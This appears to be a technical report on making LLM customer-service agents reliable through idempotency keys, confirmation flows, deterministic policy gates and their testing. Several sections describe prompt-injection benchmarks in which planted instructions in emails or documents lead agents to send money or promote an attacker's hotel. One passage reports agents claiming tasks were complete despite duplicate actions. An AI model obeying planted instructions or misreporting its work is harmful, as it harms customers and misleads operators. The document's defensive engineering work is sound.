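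The six strongest models almost never duplicated an action when only the reply was lost (0.5% of cases), because they checked first. Checking doesn't help when the original request is still in progress. For example, an agent looks for a refund, finds none and sends a second request, and then both go through. Li proves that no amount of checking can fully solve this without a known limit on how long a request can take. Until the first request takes effect, the agent can't tell whether it was lost or is just slow, so an agent that eventually retries lost requests will also retry slow ones. Waiting longer before checking helps only if the delay is short. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of cases.

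When keys were available, most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off their first attempt. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, such as the old key with "-retry1" added, and both retries produced a duplicate. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key did. Code should therefore create the key, and the model should never handle it. Automatic retries in the harness also need keys, because retrying without them cut the share of tasks in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. The airline can't rely on the agent to report duplicates either, because in 90% of the cases with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete.

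The key has to identify the intended action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent, the type of action, its details and the current time period. With this method, a retry just after the period ends gets a new key, and two intended payments of the same amount within one period get the same key. For the airline, the number of the saved refund order is a better key because it stays the same however late the retry comes.

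### Confirming the exact action

The airline's policy requires the customer's explicit agreement before a cancellation. A developer might add an argument called `customer_confirmed`, but the model would fill it in and can be wrong about what the customer agreed to. Of the calls that Sankar and colleagues' system stopped, 338 were attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation.

A safer design splits the action into two stages, *prepare* and *commit*. The model can call only the first.

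```
prepare_cancellation(booking_number):
    run every check, but change nothing
    save an action: customer, booking, revision, refund amount, expiry time
    show these details to the customer with a Confirm button

when the customer presses Confirm:
    begin transaction
        refuse if the action is used or expired, or the booking has changed
        run every check again
        cancel the booking, save the refund order, mark the action as used
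    end transaction
```

The button is part of the airline's website or app, so its signal doesn't pass through the model. Sankar and colleagues likewise tie each confirmation to one exact proposal and one revision of the records, and let the agent use it only once. The model therefore can't get a yes for one booking and cancel another, or reuse an old yes. If the records change after the customer sees the details, for example because the airline moves the flight, the confirmation no longer counts and the tool has to prepare the action again.

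The prepare stage also lets the customer see the cost of an action before it happens. Host Tools has a separate request that returns the reasons Airbnb currently accepts for a cancellation and the penalty the host would pay. The caller then sends one of those reasons exactly as listed.

Because of the extra step, some customers will close the window without pressing the button and believe that they have cancelled. The airline can send a reminder before the prepared action expires, and should count how often customers make this mistake.

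### Undoing earlier steps

Some requests need several actions that can't share a transaction. To move a customer to another airline's flight, for example, the code might reserve the new seat, charge the fare difference and cancel the old booking. If the last step fails, the customer has paid for two trips. A *compensating action* reverses the effect of an earlier step. Here, the code refunds the charge and releases the seat.

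Ordinary code should run compensating actions, because a model that stops halfway would leave the customer with two bookings. Each action also needs an idempotency key and a list of failures for staff to follow up, since a compensating refund can time out like any other refund.

Compensation restores the records but may not undo the harm. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice and may have gone overdrawn in the meantime. Some steps have no compensation. An email can't be unsent, and Host Tools warns that a cancellation on Airbnb can't be undone. The code should do the reversible steps first and the irreversible one last, so that no later failure can require undoing it.

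### Valid formats and wrong values

Many model services can force a tool call to follow a fixed format. Before the decoder picks each token, the software gives every token that would break the format a probability of zero. If the format allows three cabin names, the model can generate only one of those three. This prevents missing arguments and invented tool names, and the retries they would cause.

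A call can follow a strict format and still contain the wrong value, such as a valid booking number that belongs to another trip. In the tests by Sankar and colleagues, 551 of the 1,702 stopped calls had an invalid form, nearly all because agents in telephone support called tools meant for the customer's own device. A strict format could have prevented at most these, about a third. The other calls were well formed but broke a rule about ownership, confirmation, the order of steps or the state of the booking. The models were fairly small, and larger ones probably make fewer formatting mistakes, so a strict format would help them even less.

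A badly designed format can itself cause errors. If the only permitted reasons for a cancellation are "illness" and "bad weather", a model cancelling an accidental booking has to give a false reason. Every such list needs an "other" or "unclear" option, and code that passes those cases to a person.

### Letting the model or the code choose the next step

A self-enforcing tool can't prevent wrongful refusals, because the model may never call it. A fixed workflow can, by putting the sequence of steps in code and calling the model only for limited judgements:

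1. The model labels the customer's message as a cancellation, a change, a question or unclear.
2. For a cancellation, code lists the customer's bookings and the customer picks one.
3. Code checks the cancellation rule.
4. If the rule allows it, code prepares the cancellation and shows the Confirm button. Otherwise the model explains the refusal, using the reason from the code.

The model can still mislabel a message or explain a refusal badly, but it can't skip the check. However, these four steps don't cover a customer who wants to cancel one trip only if another can be moved to Friday.

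*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba, develops this approach into a general system. An expert writes the procedure as an ordinary program, called a blueprint, and an engine executes it. The program calls the model at set points, for example to interpret an error log, but the program determines the order of the steps.

The first version of the paper tested the system on τ-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system succeeded on 77.0% of retail tasks and 56.0% of airline tasks, compared with 69.2% and 46.0% when the same model chose its own tool calls. The paper reports an average success rate of 67.7% for the system and an average gain of 10.1 points, but the average of 77.0 and 56.0 is 66.5, so the gain is 8.9 points.

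It is unclear which part of the system produced the gain. Qiu and colleagues added the parts one at a time. The success rate rose by about one point when they added the coded workflow, then by nearly 12 points when they added a step that checks a proposed action against the rules and asks the model to reconsider. They state that every row of this comparison uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the first two rows exactly match the paper's results elsewhere for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, so much of the 12-point jump may come from a change of model. The airline tasks were also the original versions, many of which had faulty answer keys.

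A later version reports results on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips under many constraints. The system produced an acceptable plan in 35.56% of cases, against 18.00% for a rival method with the same model, and constraint violations fell from 275 to 11. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains to enforcing the rules in code, not to describing them in more detail. Nearly two-thirds of the plans still failed, so following a fixed procedure is often not enough to complete such tasks.

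They also describe two workflows that diagnose software faults inside the company. In one, unsafe actions fell from six a quarter to none. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, and people review every result. Still, their explanation is plausible. The code stops when a required condition fails, whereas an unconstrained agent might have invented a cause and continued.

The workflows took less effort to write than one might expect. The three measured in the paper have 87 to 332 lines of code. Of 53 workflows that people wrote with help from agents, more than 90% passed a basic test within five rounds of revision. Some of the others had contradictory business rules, and someone had to resolve the contradictions before the code could be written.

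*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Models translated programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. The models, instructions and tools stayed the same, and the only difference was whether fixed code or the model chose the steps.

| Model | Tests passed, fixed steps | Tests passed, model's choice | Fully successful runs, fixed steps | Fully successful runs, model's choice |
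|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 96.1% | 95.8% | 87.2% | 90.6% |

When the models chose the steps, they produced a fully correct program more often, but their worst results were worse. Both differences are small, and the results table has no confidence intervals. The difference in cost is much clearer. With fixed steps, the models used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens, and for one group of programs a successful translation cost about $40 instead of more than $140.

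The small advantage in successful runs is useful in translation, where tests can reject the bad programs. For live cancellations, the airline has more reason to prefer fixed steps, though it can still let the model choose freely when searching for flights or answering questions. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar mixture for open-ended work, in which the model chooses each step inside a loop but code limits the number of steps and decides when to stop.

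The airline can change this choice over time. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) starts with agents working on a problem and turns their proven methods into fixed workflows. It estimates that a task uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens when agents run it, 1,000 to 5,000 when a workflow calls a model at certain stages, and none when it runs as pure code. A model can also help write that code. In *Compiled AI* (2026), a model generates small functions in advance, and these must pass security checks and tests before they run as ordinary software.

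### The wrong one of two bookings

A self-enforcing tool can't catch a valid call that names the wrong booking. The customer with two bookings asks the agent to cancel her $240 economy ticket, but the model passes the number of her $360 business-class ticket. The number has the right format, she owns the booking, and business-class tickets can be cancelled. The refund is correct for that ticket and below every limit, and the idempotency key ensures that she gets it only once. SASY uses a similar case from *τ²-Bench*, in which the agent has seen an unrelated business-class reservation before the customer asks to cancel a basic economy one.

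Her last protection is the confirmation screen, which should show the route, date and cabin in large type and not just a booking number. But she has just asked for a cancellation and may press the button without reading the screen. If she picks the booking from a list herself, as in the fixed workflow, the model can no longer choose the wrong one, but she can still tap the wrong line. The database will then contain a cancellation that followed every rule, and the airline may learn of the mistake only when she arrives at the airport for the business-class flight.

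## Checking tool calls before they run

A team can't always build a rule into the tool that performs the action. The airline might issue compensation certificates through another company's software, which it can't edit. Other rules involve several tools, or depend on earlier parts of the conversation that the tool has no record of. In these cases the team can add a *gate*, deterministic code between the model and the tools that allows or rejects each proposed call before it runs.

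*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* presents a gate called FORGE, which can enforce the rule that an agent may publish code only if every recent edit has since passed a security scan. Neither the editing tool nor the publishing tool has enough information to enforce this rule, but a gate that records calls to both does. In one demonstration, the agent wrote a search page that passed its ordinary tests but let visitors run their own database commands. The gate blocked publication until the agent had run the scan, which found the fault, and repaired the code.

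Where the team can edit the tool, the rule should still go there, because it then also covers calls from staff and other programs.

### One certificate, refused and then allowed

The airline's policy allows a certificate of $50 per passenger for a delayed flight. The customer must ask for it and have silver or gold membership, travel insurance or a business-class ticket. The agent may send it only after changing or cancelling the booking with a different tool.

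Suppose a silver member and her son are booked on a flight that is running four hours late. She asks for compensation, and the model generates a call to `send_certificate` for $100. The call then goes through four steps:

1. The harness passes the call to the gate instead of the tool.
2. The gate reads the customer's identity from the login session, the booking and the delay from the airline's records, and the earlier tool calls from the log.
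3. It evaluates the rule.
4. It allows the call, rejects it with a reason, or holds it until a person decides.

The rule could look like this, with a check for repeat certificates added to the airline's policy:

```
before send_certificate(customer_number, amount):
    if customer_number ≠ session.customer: reject "wrong customer"
    booking = this customer's booking on a delayed flight
    if there is none: reject "no delay on record"
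    if the customer is not silver or gold, and the booking
       has no insurance and was not business class: reject "not eligible"
    if the log shows no change or cancellation since the delay:
        reject "change or cancel the booking first"
    if amount ≠ 50 × passengers: reject "wrong amount"
    if a certificate for this delay exists: reject "already sent"
    if it is unclear whether the customer asked: ask a person
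    allow
```

The log shows no change to the booking, so the gate rejects the call. The model explains why, and the customer moves to a flight the next morning. The model then generates an identical call, and the gate allows it.

The wording of a rejection affects what the agent does next. In one of FORGE's tests, agents had to register before querying a US government database of drug labels. The gate blocked 40 queries across 15 runs, each time naming the registration tool, and the agents reached the right answer in all 15. Progent, another gate, has a vaguer default message that includes the instruction to "try other tools or arguments". This might lead the airline's agent to try different amounts until one passes.

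### What a rule can refer to

The simplest rules use only the tool's name and arguments. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that uses such rules. A rule might allow an agent to send messages, but only to Alice. Such a rule can't distinguish the two certificate calls, because their names and arguments are identical. Progent handles this by changing the rules during the run. A language model writes the first set from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A *solver*, a program that can prove whether one set of conditions lies inside another, then compares the new rules with the old. The new rules take effect automatically unless they allow an additional call, in which case they need approval.

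A developer can also write checks that depend on earlier steps in the run. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, conditions to check and a response. The conditions are ordinary functions that can examine the run so far. Before a bank transfer, for example, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and ask the user if not. A rule can also respond by stopping, taking a fixed action or having the model reconsider its plan, which leaves the decision to the model.

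FORGE also records where information came from. It keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link wherever one event may have influenced a later one. Suppose a customer uploads a travel agency's letter containing an account number for refunds. A rule that checks only a tool call's arguments can't tell where the number came from, but a FORGE rule can trace it to the letter and reject it because it did not come from the payment records. FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a database language that always reaches a single answer from a finite set of facts. No model takes part in the decision unless a rule's author deliberately calls one.

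*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces each call and its context to a list of facts, each with a few permitted values, such as whether the task allows this tool or whether an approval is still outstanding. Code works out most of these facts, but a model reads the text to supply others, such as where an argument came from. Fixed rules then determine whether the call is allowed. Before release, a solver searches every combination of values for one that the rules would allow but a stated safety requirement forbids.

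### Calls that no rule covers, and rules that conflict

Every gate needs a default for calls that match no rule. Progent rejects them, AgentSpec lets them through, and FORGE leaves the choice to the team. If the team forgets a rule, a gate that rejects by default soon leads to complaints from customers the agent couldn't help, while a gate that allows by default can let wrong actions through for months without anyone noticing. The airline can allow unmatched calls that only look up information and reject those that change anything.

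In the published procedure for Agentao, a runtime by Jin and colleagues, a call that matches no rule goes ahead unless someone has marked its tool as needing confirmation. This default is less strict than their description of Agentao as blocking calls when authority is ambiguous.

Missing facts can also leave a call uncovered by any rule. FORGE's Datalog treats a fact that is not on record as false. One of its airline rules rejects a cancellation if the agent has looked up the booking and no ground for cancellation applies. If the agent never looked up the booking, this rule doesn't match, so the policy needs a second rule that requires the lookup.

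When one rule allows a call and another rejects it, FORGE and Progent both reject the call. This is safer when several people write rules, but it makes exceptions harder to add. If the managers add a rule that allows certificates for everyone stranded by a storm, the old eligibility rule will keep rejecting ordinary members until someone writes the exception into it. Agentao instead applies groups of rules in a fixed order, starting with absolute bans. Rules from the application that runs the agent come before those of the general permission mode, so they can allow something the mode would deny.

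Progent can also apply an organisation's general rules before those for the current task. A call that the general rules ban is always blocked, but one they don't mention passes to the task's rules, which can allow it. Shi and colleagues state that the combined rules never allow more than the general rules alone, but this procedure doesn't guarantee that.

### Outages, late changes and other routes

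If the gate crashes or can't reach the records, the harness must either block calls or let them through unchecked. At 2,000 cancellation requests a day, a ten-minute outage would block about 14, and those customers could try again later. Unchecked calls would have only the protection that the tool itself provides. The airline should therefore block changes to bookings and payments during an outage but let flight searches continue. The error message should make clear that the check was unavailable, or the model may tell an eligible customer that she doesn't qualify.

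The check is rarely slow enough to justify skipping it. FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond with 32 agents running at once, and Wang and colleagues measured under three milliseconds per check in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. Rejections add more time because the model has to respond to them. In the drug-label test, they helped raise the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds.

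The records can also change between the check and the action, and the gate can't put another company's tool in a transaction to prevent this. Instead, it can save a "certificate pending" entry in its own database before it releases a certificate call, and reject any second call that arrives while the first is pending. Waiting for human approval makes the gap longer. If an employee takes ten minutes to answer, the gate has to check the rule again before it releases the call.

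The gate's own log can also lag behind events, so FORGE waits until its copy of the history includes everything that led to the call. It can still miss part of that history if one operation starts several tasks that send their own messages.

A gate checks only the calls that pass through it. FORGE covers several agent frameworks and two common libraries for web requests, but not a program that opens its own network connection. Shi and colleagues warn that Progent can't check an agent's built-in tools when it runs as a separate proxy, although it can when developers add it to the agent's code. Calls that bypass the gate can't change a booking if the agent doesn't hold the booking system's credential. FORGE can add that credential to a web request after approving it, so the booking system would refuse a request that bypassed the gate.

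The agent can also cause harm through its replies. In one set of 4,745 test runs with planted instructions, ten attacks succeeded despite FORGE, and in all ten the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final message. Likewise, the airline's gate would not stop the agent from promising a refund that the customer can't have.

### What gates prevent and what they cost

Researchers usually test these gates by planting instructions in material the agent reads. In the AgentDojo benchmark, for example, an email might contain an instruction to send money to a stranger. The researchers count how often the agent carries out the planted instruction and how often it completes the user's task. The next table gives both figures with and without each gate.

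| Gate | Benchmark and model | Planted instructions carried out | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, tested by Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| FORGE | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| Progent, tested by Zhang and colleagues | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.1% → 0.8% | 87.8% → 81.6% |
| ActGov | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
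| Progent, tested by Zhang and colleagues | AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.6% → 1.4% | 76.7% → 21.7% |
| ActGov | AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |

All three gates stopped most of the planted instructions. People trying to get around a gate may still find gaps that no benchmark covers.

The drop in completed tasks varies much more. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AgentDojo, ActGov prevented about 6 attacks per 100 attacked runs but lost about 12 of every 100 ordinary tasks. That may be acceptable if an attack empties a bank account and a lost task means a call to customer service, but it would not be if the gate mostly blocked harmless lookups.

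The share of ordinary tasks an agent completes under FORGE depends heavily on the rule. Under a stricter policy, which blocks every consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text, the agent completed only 33.2% of them. Checking where each argument came from raised this to 62.5%, with about the same protection. In all three tests, including the one without a gate, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which made the model less likely to follow planted instructions.

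AgentDyn is harder because agents often have to follow legitimate instructions they find during a task. ActGov did much better on it than Progent, but its rules were prepared more thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues built them from half of the benchmark's own test cases, with ten rounds of revision by GPT-5.5 and human review, whereas Progent's model writes its rules during the task. When the researchers used ActGov's rules on the benchmark they were not built for, the agent completed 10.0% of ordinary tasks on AgentDyn and 22.4% on AgentDojo, less than with Progent both times. A company whose agent does one well-defined job can prepare rules as ActGov does, but a general-purpose assistant gets too many unfamiliar tasks for that.

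Wang and colleagues also tested AgentSpec on a household robot and a programming agent. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in some categories, such as pouring water on a laptop. With the rules it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The paper reports that the rules caught over 90% of the programming agent's unsafe programs, but its counts show that they flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The higher figure appears to exclude two categories in which the agent had not written the fault that the test asked for.

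### When a model writes the rules

Writing rules by hand is slow, so all four systems can use a model to draft them. The gate still applies each rule consistently, but when a model drafts the rules, their content depends partly on chance.

A test in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* shows how much this can matter. A model translated the airline's written policy into FORGE rules five separate times. The researchers tested each version on three tasks that had not been used in the translation, running each task five times. A human-written policy passed all 15 runs.

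| Translation | Successful runs out of 15 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 10 |

Seven of the eight failures came from one task, in which the gate blocked a legitimate cancellation. The main mistake was that the rules required an approved reason, such as illness, for every cancellation, although the policy requires one only when the customer relies on insurance.

Before the test, the researchers checked the translations by using the same model again to judge each decision in a set of recorded conversations. They revised the rules until the rules agreed with those judgements or they had traced the disagreement to a wrong label. But the recording they traced the fault to contained only three attempted cancellations, and the model had judged all three to be forbidden, so a rule that blocked every cancellation would have agreed perfectly. The recordings should have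 included cancellations that the policy allows, and someone other than the model should have labelled them.

The choice of model to write the rules also affects how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. Zhang and colleagues had three models write rules from the same instructions and examples, then used the rules without human review. All three sets of rules stopped nearly every attack, but the agent completed 53% of ordinary tasks with one set and 28% with another.

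Models also tend to write rules that are too narrow or too broad. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for AgentSpec, some rules protected only the files named in the examples and missed similar ones. When told to prevent unsafe pouring, the model banned all pouring, including watering plants. The rules caught 87% of risky programs. For the household robot, the paper gives two conflicting figures for the share of risky cases caught, 96% and 71%.

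A solver can find contradictions and unintended permissions, but it can't check whether a rule matches what the managers meant. The airline can therefore have a model draft the rules once, ask someone who knows the policy to correct them, and then freeze them. Progent's approach is riskier for this purpose because its model writes new rules for each request, so two customers with the same request may face different rules.

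### When a model supplies the facts or reviews the call

Randomness can also enter through the facts that the gate checks. The last condition in the certificate rule depends on whether the customer asked for compensation. "This delay has cost me a night's hotel" might be a request or only a complaint. If a model decides, its answer may vary from run to run. If it wrongly finds a request in 3% of the conversations that contain none, the gate will let through 3% of the certificates that it should have stopped for this reason. A form with a "Request compensation" button would remove the need for a model to decide.

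ActGov limits this risk by asking its model only narrow questions with fixed answers. An error can then make one fact wrong but can't change the rule. The solver's proof doesn't cover such errors, because it assumes the facts are correct.

A *model reviewer* goes further and makes the whole judgement. It can handle rules that code can't. In one of FORGE's demonstrations, a manager asks a personal assistant when an employee is free. The assistant's first draft mentioned medical appointments and stress at work. A reviewing model found that the draft gave reasons as well as times, and the gate blocked it. The second draft gave only the times. The paper acknowledges that missing such details would breach the employee's privacy, but it doesn't measure how often the reviewer misses them.

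When code can check a rule, a reviewer is a poor substitute for that check. Suppose 500 customers a day ask for cancellations they have no right to, and the agent proposes the cancellation in 8% of these cases, or 40 a day. A reviewer that misses 5% of these forbidden calls would let two through each day, while a correct rule in code would let none through. The reviewer would also block some legitimate cancellations.

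The published comparisons support using code where possible. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues found that three models trained to detect planted instructions often missed attacks and raised false alarms. A mixed approach did better in FORGE's tests. A model chose a list of permitted tools from the user's request, before the agent read anything else, and code enforced the list. The agent completed more ordinary tasks than it did under FORGE's rules (73.4% compared with 62.5%), but it also carried out more of the planted instructions (3.1% compared with 0.9%).

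### Asking a person

Some decisions, such as whether a doctor's letter supports an insurance claim, need a person. The main danger is *approval fatigue*, in which people who get too many requests approve them without reading them.

Shi and colleagues tested the extreme case on AgentDojo. When Progent automatically approved every new permission, 1.0% of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every new permission, none did. The difference is small because the first set of rules, without any updates, already cuts successful attacks from 39.9% to 2.5%. If the airline relied only on staff to stop wrong cancellations, and they carelessly approved every request, it would have no protection.

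Neither result shows how carefully an employee would read the hundredth approval request of the day, but the gate can reduce the number of requests. Only 6% of Progent's rule changes needed approval, because the solver could show that the rest allowed nothing new.

False alarms make fatigue more likely. The researchers inspected all 333 programs that AgentSpec's rules flagged and judged 58 to be harmless. All 58 were in four of the 25 risk categories, where every flagged program was harmless. An employee who kept getting requests to approve harmless programs would soon learn to approve them automatically, and might then miss a dangerous one. The team should correct or remove a rule that keeps raising false alarms.

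The person also needs enough information to decide. In another benchmark, some attacks used tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools, and Shi and colleagues doubted that people could tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. The airline's approval screen should therefore show the booking, the amount and the relevant records directly, not just the model's summary. If nobody answers in time, the gate should reject the call and notify the customer that the request is still waiting for staff.

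Customers approve actions too. FORGE's airline rules accept a yes from any earlier point in the conversation and don't tie it to a particular booking. A yes to changing one booking could therefore count as a yes to cancelling another, a problem the Confirm button avoids.

The airline can measure fatigue by mixing a few test requests with known answers into the real ones, without affecting actual bookings. If staff approve more of the forbidden test requests late in a shift, the airline needs more reviewers or fewer requests.

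## Testing whether the checks work

A gate can fail in several ways, and each needs its own test. Its rule may contain a mistake. The rule may be right, but the agent may respond to a rejection by repeating the same call until the customer gives up. Or the gate may stop so few mistakes that customers see no difference.

| What the team wants to know | Test | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Does the gate decide correctly? | Unit tests, property tests and replay of recorded calls | Wrong rejections and wrong approvals |
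| Does the agent recover after a rejection? | Repeated runs that continue from a rejection | Runs that end correctly, and repeated calls |
| Do customers get the right result more often? | Paired runs with and without the gate | Success rate, pass^k and broken rules |

### Unit tests and property tests

A gate gives the same decision every time if no model supplies its facts, so each test needs only one run. A *unit test* gives the gate one call and one set of records and compares its decision with the expected one. The most useful cases lie near a boundary, such as a booking that is one minute short of 24 hours old, one that is a minute over, and one made late at night in another time zone. Someone other than the programmer should work out the expected decisions from the written policy. Otherwise the tests may repeat any mistake the programmer made in reading it.

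The team can test all 64 combinations of the six facts in the cancellation rule. The certificate rule also depends on amounts, times and earlier calls, which give far too many combinations to list. A *property test* generates thousands of random cases and checks a statement that should hold in every one. The airline could use these:

- A rejected call leaves the database unchanged.
- If a booking is too old to cancel now, it is still too old an hour later.
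- Changing what the customer says, but not the records, doesn't change whether a recent booking qualifies.
- For every rule, the agent can make some sequence of permitted calls that satisfies it.

Checking the last property catches a fault that tests of single decisions can miss. In *NOMOS*, a model was given an instruction to authenticate retail customers first, and it wrote a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so. The rule also blocked the only two tools that could authenticate a customer, so no conversation could have got past this point. The system finds such faults by comparing each rule with a list of the tools that can satisfy it. When the researchers switched off all their checks of this kind, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. But the system examines one rule at a time, so it would miss two rules that each block the tool the other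 needs.

The code around the gate needs tests too. Of the 1,702 calls that Sankar and colleagues stopped, 72 ran into a fault in how that code handled the precision of prices. Errors can also go unnoticed. Reddy and colleagues built gates that let a call through if the gate crashes, so a gate that crashed every time would block nothing and appear to have found no violations.

Test software can report a pass without running its tests. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release check that passed whenever it counted no violations. For two weeks, one part of the check ran neither of its two tests and so always passed. A test report should therefore show a failure unless the expected number of tests ran. The team can also delete one condition from a rule and confirm that at least one test then fails.

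### Replaying recorded calls

Invented cases cover only the situations somebody thought of. To find others, the team can replay calls from recorded runs through the gate, using the records as they stood at the time of each call. This takes little time or compute because no model runs.

Replaying logged runs that had a gate shows whether the gate's decisions are repeatable. Sankar and colleagues reproduced all 7,720 decisions from their live runs this way. A mismatch would have meant that a decision depended on something missing from the log.

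Replaying runs that had no gate shows what a new rule would have blocked. *NOMOS* looks for rejections in runs that the benchmark scored as successful, since a rule that blocks many calls there is probably wrong. One telephone-support policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model that drafted the rules reversed this and banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. On replay, the rule blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The same condition applied to the tool that resumes a suspended phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls. A team therefore needs to review a rule separately for each tool it covers, because discarding this whole rule would have removed a useful check.

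Zhang and colleagues similarly use records of ordinary tasks to find rules that are too strict, and observed failures to find missing ones.

A rule can be right even if it rejects many actions. On the airline tasks, the confirmation rule would have blocked 5 of the 6 new bookings in successful runs. Most such rejections happened because the agent made a second change after only one yes from the customer. Someone who knows the policy has to decide whether one yes can cover both changes.

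Replay also can't show what the agent would do after a rejection. The recorded conversation simply continues as if the call had gone through.

### Precision and recall

A gate's *precision* is the share of its rejections that are right. Its *recall* is the share of forbidden calls that it rejects.

precision = forbidden calls rejected / all calls rejected

recall = forbidden calls rejected / all forbidden calls proposed

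Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 cancellations, with these invented results.

| | Rejected | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Permitted | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 45 | 955 | 1,000 |

The precision is 40/45, or 89%, and the recall is 40/50, or 80%. A log of rejections contains only the 45 calls in the first column. Staff can calculate the precision by reading those calls, but they can't calculate the recall, because the ten forbidden calls that the gate missed are among the 955 it allowed.

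To estimate recall, staff also have to check some of the allowed calls. If they check 200 at random and find two forbidden ones, the best estimate is that the gate missed about ten in all. But the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 34, so recall could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. Testing the gate on forbidden calls written for the purpose gives a more precise figure, but only for the kinds of mistake that the test's author included.

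*NOMOS* shows how far precision and recall can differ. It replayed recorded retail runs through the rules its system had compiled and through a separate handwritten set. The compiled rules rejected 151 calls that would have changed something, and the handwritten rules rejected all of them too, so precision measured against the handwritten rules was 100%. But the handwritten rules rejected 188 such calls in total, so recall was only 80%.

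The standard that the checks are tested against can also be wrong. On the airline tasks, the handwritten rules rejected all 228 calls that the compiled rules rejected. But both sets stopped customers with basic economy tickets from changing only their cabin, which the policy allows. The researchers found this mistake by having a different model review a sample of the rejections, then checking the disputed ones against the transcripts. The airline should likewise have someone who hasn't seen the gate's rules label calls using the policy and the records.

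Precision also depends on the agent. Suppose a gate rejects every forbidden call and, by mistake, 1% of permitted ones. If 50 of 1,000 calls are forbidden, its precision is about 84%. If a better model proposes only five forbidden calls, the same gate's precision falls to 33%. A gate that helps a weak agent can therefore hinder a strong one, so the team needs to repeat the audit when it changes the model.

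### The airline experiment

In July 2026, Reddy and colleagues published a test of a whole system with and without gates. They ran all 50 airline tasks from τ²-Bench five times in each condition. GPT-4o mini was the agent and GPT-4.1 played the customer, both at a temperature of zero. The gated version had four gates, each of which read the database before a change and returned a reason if it rejected the call:

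- The cancellation gate checked the airline's rules on who may cancel.
- The baggage gate rejected wrong charges for bags and forbidden removals.
- The passenger gate rejected any change in the number of passengers.
- The read-first gate rejected changes to a record that the agent had not looked up.

They then repeated the experiment with 15 new seeds per task, and ran a smaller test with GPT-5.2.

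| Agent and runs per task | Successful runs without gates | Successful runs with gates | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 5 | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | 12.4 points (4.0 to 21.2) |
| GPT-4o mini, 15 new | 231 of 750 (30.8%) | 323 of 750 (43.1%) | 12.3 points (4.1 to 21.3) |
| GPT-5.2, 5 | 153 of 250 (61.2%) | 179 of 250 (71.6%) | 10.4 points (0.4 to 20.8) |

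The gain in the second experiment was almost identical, so it is unlikely to have come from a lucky set of runs. But the interval from the paired comparison was no narrower with three times as many runs, because extra runs of the same 50 tasks don't reduce data noise.

The agent also became more consistent. It succeeded in all five runs on 13 of the 50 tasks, up from 4, so its pass^5 rose from 8.0% to 26.0%.

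Without gates, about 137 of the agent's 176 failures (78%) were silent. A gate explicitly rejects a forbidden change, so the agent can respond. However, the net gain with gates was 31 successful runs, less than a quarter of the number of silent failures. Gates can't prevent wrongful refusals or permitted changes that the customer didn't want.

If the gates caused the gain, it should appear mainly on tasks where they rejected something. They did so on 26 tasks, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, or 19.2 points before rounding. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a change small enough to be chance. Weighting each gain by its share of the tasks gives the overall result:

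26/50 × 19.2 + 24/50 × 5.0 ≈ 12.4 points

About 10 of the 12.4 points therefore come from tasks where a gate intervened. The split may understate the gates' effect, because a task is placed in the group where no gate fired only if the agent proposed nothing the gates would reject in any of its five gated runs. This tends to put tasks with unusually good gated runs in that group, which could explain some of its 5-point rise.

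A gate clearly helped in a task where the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. In tests with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, the agent succeeded in all 16 gated runs and in at most one of 16 without gates, because the gate checked the booking record instead of relying on the customer's claims.

The evidence from GPT-5.2 is weaker because the researchers did not repeat that test and its interval almost reaches zero. The pattern was similar, though. Success rose from 33.3% to 66.7% on the 18 tasks where a gate intervened and fell slightly, from 76.9% to 74.4%, on the other 32. On three of the 18 tasks, the agent did worse with the gates.

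### Auditing each gate

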